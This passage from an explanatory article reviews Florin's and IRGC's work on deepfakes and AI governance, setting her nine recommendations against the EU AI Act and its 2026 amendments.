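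Collins was fairly hopeful in 2019 that continued research would keep detection ahead of all but the most sophisticated forgers. But by May 2021, Collins and Ebrahimi considered the race between forgers and detectors unwinnable beyond the short term, as they wrote in *Risk governance and the rise of deepfakes* (2021), which Florin reviewed. The winner of a detection contest organised by Facebook and others was only 65% accurate. Even a detector with 99.9% accuracy would misjudge about 720 of the roughly 720,000 hours of video that users were uploading to YouTube every day, if its errors were spread evenly.

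The 2021 article therefore gave more attention to provenance, secure information about where a picture or video came from and how it has been changed. Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC were leading one such scheme. Provenance helps honest publishers prove that their material is genuine, but a video without this information is not necessarily fake.

Collins and Ebrahimi also wrote that most users lacked the skills and resources to make high-quality fakes, and that voices were particularly difficult to fake. Both statements were out of date by 2026, when ordinary users could generate realistic video from a written description and copy a voice from a short recording.

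### TRIGGER and governance "by" technology

IRGC's next digital project, TRIGGER ("Trends in Global Governance and Europe's Role"), had a broader subject. The EU funded this research project through its Horizon 2020 programme, and the Centre for European Policy Studies led it. IRGC led the work on digital technology, which covered machine learning, data protection, blockchain and open-source standards. IRGC's conference briefing dates the project to 2019–2021, while IRGC's *Digital technology and EU governance (2019-2022)* dates it to 2019–2022.

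The work distinguished making rules for technology (governance *of* technology) from using technology to govern (governance *by* technology). A law on how banks may use AI to assess borrowers is an example of the first, and a public authority letting an algorithm decide who receives a benefit is an example of the second. The two overlap, because an authority that governs by algorithm also needs rules for the algorithm. The 2018 report had already touched on this by proposing that policymakers define their goals clearly enough for engineers to build them into the software. That is easier for a speed limit than for fairness, because people disagree about what is fair.

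Florin opened an online conference on the subject on 18 November 2020 with Larus and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies. IRGC's briefing, *Governance Of and By Digital Technology* (2020), discussed the danger that algorithms would take decisions away from people or make those decisions worse. It also covered who should be in charge, and whether it was healthy that large companies had taken the lead in deciding how to use facial recognition.

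The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Joanna Bryson gave the keynote talks. Other speakers discussed Covid-19 contact-tracing apps, which had forced governments to weigh privacy against public health quickly. Florin moderated the last session, on the use of digital technology in policymaking. In that session, a European Commission official spoke about blockchain, and the EPFL computer scientist Bryan Ford gave a talk titled "When and why Machine Learning should never, ever be used in governance".

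### Unfinished work and an objection

IRGC held one more digital workshop, on digital currencies, in 2022. It ended its summary of the programme with an unsigned remark that there "would be much more to do". It suggested restricting generative AI to uses and users that would not harm society, and studying the longer-term benefits and risks of AI. The centre closed in 2023 before it could start a project on either subject.

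Some technical experts did not welcome this kind of work. In a note to their 2025 retrospective, Morgan and colleagues recall that these experts thought existing rules on AI risks were slowing innovation. The note does not name them or give examples, so it is hard to judge how strong the complaint was. It is plausible in principle, as the outdated rule on metal casting shows. Planned adaptive regulation partly answers it, because regulators can allow a product early and tighten or relax the rules as evidence comes in. But a company deciding whether to invest also wants to know what the rules will be in five years.

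## What did Florin recommend for governing AI?

Florin's main advice was to start with algorithms that make important decisions about people without proper human oversight. It is the first of nine recommendations that Florin (2022), in *Nine recommendations for the governance of AI systems*, addressed to the EU and to national governments. In plain words, they are:

1. Regulate algorithmic decision-making first.
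2. Be clear about which rules rest on principles and which on risks.
3. Consider precaution for some uses of AI.
4. Regulate particular uses, not the technology itself.
5. Invest in technology that protects privacy and deserves trust.
6. Decide which uses to ban whatever their benefits.
7. Explain what "digital sovereignty" means and what it would cost.
8. Weigh public regulation against standards, codes of conduct and other private rules.
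9. Plan how to work with the United States, China and other powers.

### Whose recommendations are they?

The article summarises a report that IRGC produced in 2021 for the TRIGGER project. Florin led the technology part of the project, and the EU's page on it, CORDIS's *TRends In Global Governance and Europe’s Role*, lists Florin as the article's only author. But a note in the article credits the 2021 report to Florin and Aengus Collins, and the disclaimer names Collins as the author of a first version. Collins therefore probably drafted the recommendations and Florin revised them. The first version was online by 30 July 2021, so the references to an American paper of December 2021 and an OECD scheme of 2022 must be later additions.

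In *Review of current governance regimes and EU initiatives concerning AI*, Collins, Florin and colleagues (2020) recommended that the EU concentrate on concrete problems in specific fields and build on its strength in protecting rights. They also wanted it to learn from experiments in its member states, keep control of its data and plan regular revisions of its rules, but they did not recommend precaution.

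When Florin's article appeared, the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

The Act matches Florin's recommendations on several points, but the dates give little reason to credit Florin with them. The European Commission published its proposal in April 2021, three months before the first version of the recommendations went online, and Florin often endorsed what it already contained. The team's 2020 paper came before the proposal, but the team also welcomed ideas in it from a Commission white paper published that February. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, on the EU's research site CORDIS, cites Florin's article, but it is TRIGGER's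 account of its own results and does not link the article to the Act.

### Decisions without human oversight

Florin starts from the principle that technology should serve people. The greatest concern is systems that both make decisions and carry them out with nobody in control, as in autonomous driving and some uses of facial recognition. Florin also gives the example of software that schedules hospital appointments, which looks harmless but can make a patient wait too long if it fails to recognise an urgent case.

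Under Florin's test, regulators should treat an AI system as high-risk and deal with it first if it makes, without appropriate human oversight, decisions that are critical for consumers or citizens.

The Act largely follows this advice, but it classes systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, using a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control. It requires developers of these systems to make human oversight possible. A listed system can be exempt if it does not materially influence the decision, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

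The Act's method has one clear advantage over Florin's test, under which a company could try to avoid strict rules by appointing a supervisor who might then approve everything the software suggests. Regulators would have to judge in each case whether the oversight was "appropriate". IRGC had explained in its 2018 report on algorithms how easily such supervision fails.

A list can leave things out. The Act lists emergency triage of patients but not ordinary appointment scheduling, so Florin's hospital example may fall outside it unless the software counts as a medical device. Self-driving cars come mostly under separate EU law on vehicle safety.

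The EU has also postponed these rules, which were due to apply to most listed uses from August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, a notice from the Danish standards body, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The main EU rules for algorithmic decisions therefore do not yet apply, almost five years after Florin put such decisions first.

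### Principles and risks

The second recommendation was that the EU be clearer about how it uses principle-based and risk-based regulation, which politicians often mix. Florin thought it needed both. *Principle-based regulation* starts from values or rights, such as fairness or privacy, that everyone must respect, however likely harm is. *Risk-based regulation* sets stricter rules when harm is more probable or more serious.

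A principle-based rule for software that screens job applicants might require only that it be fair, and this would apply equally to a bakery hiring one assistant and a bank hiring thousands. The difficulty is deciding what fairness means. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply, and 60 of the younger and 40 of the older are qualified. Software that picks exactly the qualified people selects 60% of the younger group and 40% of the older group. To select half of each group, it would have to reject ten qualified younger applicants and accept ten unqualified older ones. Both results are fair in some sense, but a programmer cannot deliver both.

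Florin recommended that before a principle becomes a rule, people must agree on what it means and developers must be able to put it into code that auditors can check. Florin cited the Veritas Consortium as an example. This group of companies broke fairness down into parts that a financial firm can assess, then wrote guidelines for credit scoring, marketing and insurance, including fraud detection.

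A risk-based regulator would instead ask how often the software wrongly rejects people, how many employers use it, and how much a rejection harms the applicant. If a thousand employers buy the same product, one error in it can shut the same person out of a thousand jobs. The regulator would impose strict duties on that product and almost none on a tool that only puts CVs into a standard layout.

Florin pointed out that risk-based rules imply that somebody must show damage or harm before a use is restricted. Collins and colleagues had welcomed the Commission's risk-based plan in 2020, noting that the approach was less common in the EU than in the United States. But they expected serious disagreement over what counts as a significant risk.

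The Act provides only some of the clarity Florin wanted. It lists recruitment software as high-risk and requires its developers to manage risks, check their data and keep records. But the listing rests on a judgement that rights are at stake, as well as on any measured rate of harm, so it is a principle expressed as a risk category. IRGC had encountered this confusion at its 2020 conference, where the law professor Karen Yeung gave a talk, listed in the programme, on why the Commission's approach was "incorrectly described as 'risk-based'".

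The Act also does not specify which of the two meanings of fairness in the example applies. The 2026 amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may make fairness easier to measure in either sense. An employer could then find out that the software selects fewer older people, but would still have to decide whether that is unfair.

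### Precaution and bans

The precautionary principle allows governments to act against a possible severe harm before the evidence is conclusive. They have mainly used it for health and the environment. Florin thought it might suit some uses of AI because digital products can spread through a society faster than researchers can study their effects. Developers would have to take protective measures until there was enough evidence that the technology would not cause severe harm, or until they had techniques to prevent it.

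Florin argued that precaution would redirect innovation rather than block it, as critics usually complain, because a company that cannot sell a product until it protects privacy has a reason to invent better protection. This is plausible where a technical solution is feasible, but otherwise the company may give up or sell elsewhere.

At the 2020 conference, the AI researcher Stuart Russell suggested a more demanding version of the idea. The algorithms that choose what people see online would go through staged trials, as new drugs do, according to EPFL's *Crossing the artificial intelligence thin red line?*. The Act is less demanding. It requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, but for most of the listed uses the developer can carry it out.

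Florin also wanted a transparent and legitimate process for deciding which uses are unacceptable regardless of their benefits. Her example was a weapon whose algorithm decides whom to kill. The Act bans some uses, including social scoring and harmful manipulation, and the 2026 amendments added two more. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the new bans cover systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. But the Act exempts military uses, so it does not cover the weapon in Florin's example.

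Florin's first and sixth recommendations are in tension. The first is to make case-by-case decisions where a ban would stop something with unacceptable risks but high benefits, while the sixth is to impose bans whatever the benefits. Florin did not explain how a regulator should tell which recommendation applies.

### Uses or the technology itself?

The fourth recommendation, the oldest, goes back to IRGC's 2018 report. Florin argued that the benefits and risks of AI arise where people use it, so policymakers should not authorise or prohibit the technology as such. They should also encourage uses that reduce risks. In the 2020 paper, Collins and colleagues compared self-driving cars, public administration and healthcare, and warned that general principles could become "window dressing" unless somebody worked out how they apply, and conflict, in each field.

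The 2021 proposal was built on the same idea, but the final Act departs from it for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. As the European Parliament's timeline explains, lawmakers added a chapter on these models, which the Act regulates according to their capabilities. For example, it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, whatever people later use the model for.

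This exception makes sense because the same language model can be used to screen job applicants and to give medical advice. Its developer cannot foresee every use, and a small company that builds a recruitment tool on the model cannot repair faults inside it. Rules that apply only to the final use would make the small company responsible for those faults. Florin's article appeared nine months before ChatGPT and does not discuss this problem.

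The Act does better on revision, which the 2020 paper recommended under the name "planned adaptive regulation". It requires the Commission to review the bans and the list of high-risk uses every year, and to evaluate the whole law every four years from 2029. The 2026 amendments came before the first full evaluation and before most of the high-risk rules applied, so there could be little evidence yet of how those rules work.

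### Technology, standards and foreign partners

The remaining recommendations go beyond what one law could do. Florin hoped that confidential computing, which protects data even during processing, would ease the trade-off between privacy and data sharing. The EU could also require software to have built-in legal rules, though Florin conceded that some might question the legitimacy of this. The Act sets rules and is not an investment programme, so it is a poor test of this recommendation.

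Florin asked governments to explain the costs as well as the benefits of digital sovereignty, which roughly means that a country keeps the value of its digital resources and can enforce its own decisions about technology. Florin wanted to know how this would affect trade, industry and competition. The question was still open in April 2026, when *High-Level Conclusions from Deep Dive on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) noted "some unclarity" about what the term means.

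The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had influenced companies and governments around the world, but Florin thought it unwise to assume that other digital laws would do the same. Standards and codes of conduct might sometimes achieve more than such laws, although they are harder to enforce. Florin also warned that the AI Act might be even harder to implement than the GDPR.

That warning has held up well. The Act combines public and private rules, because companies can use technical standards to show that they comply. But the standards were late, and according to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the postponement was partly meant to allow them to be ready first.

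Florin expected that the EU, the United States and China could reach only a very thin agreement, but that the EU and the United States alone could reach a much larger one. In 2020 her team answered "a strong 'yes'" to the question of whether the EU could influence AI governance worldwide. Her expectation of a larger agreement with the United States now looks optimistic. The law professor Florence G'Sell told Renaissance Numérique (2026) that the AI Act would not spread abroad as the GDPR did, because President Trump was trying to dismantle European regulations.

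### Does the Act ask too much?

Critics of the approach Florin endorsed include Raposo (2026), who argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave Brussels more time. Postponing the duties until December 2027 does not fix any flaws in them.

The best reply is that missing standards caused much of the difficulty. A company that must keep its data "sufficiently representative" can spend a lot on lawyers to find out what that means, whereas it could simply follow a clear technical standard. Job applicants also cannot inspect the software that rejects them, so they depend on someone checking it beforehand. This reply answers the complaint about timing better than the complaint about burden. If the standards turn out to be long and expensive to follow,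 small firms will still face a heavy burden, even though the requirements will be clearer.

G'Sell has the opposite worry, that the EU sends a contradictory signal by adopting ambitious rules and then postponing them. It is too early to say who is right, because nobody has yet had to comply with most of the high-risk rules. The law firm DLA Piper stresses that the amendments neither suspend the Act nor amount to wholesale deregulation.

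### Florin's other statements on AI

When closing the 2020 conference, Florin also said that AI is a means to an end and that "as societies we need a goal", according to EPFL. Florin suggested that something like the European Green Deal, the EU's sustainability programme, might give the digital transformation a purpose, since society had not yet agreed on one.

Not everyone at the conference accepted that AI could be a means of government. The EPFL computer scientist Bryan Ford was happy for a sensor to use AI to measure a car's speed, but not for AI to decide whether the police should stop the driver. He argued that machine learning learns from the past, so a government that relies on it will tend to repeat the past, including its injustices. Florin's article takes the milder view that algorithms already inform and sometimes carry out public functions for the benefit of society, and it discusses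 what rules they need.

Florin seems to have published nothing under their own name on general-purpose models, and their signed writing on AI predates today's AI agents. The first recommendation fits agents well because they take many actions without asking anyone. The fourth fits them less well because the same agent may book a hospital appointment, apply for a loan and sort job applications, so a regulator who works field by field would have to decide which rules apply to it.
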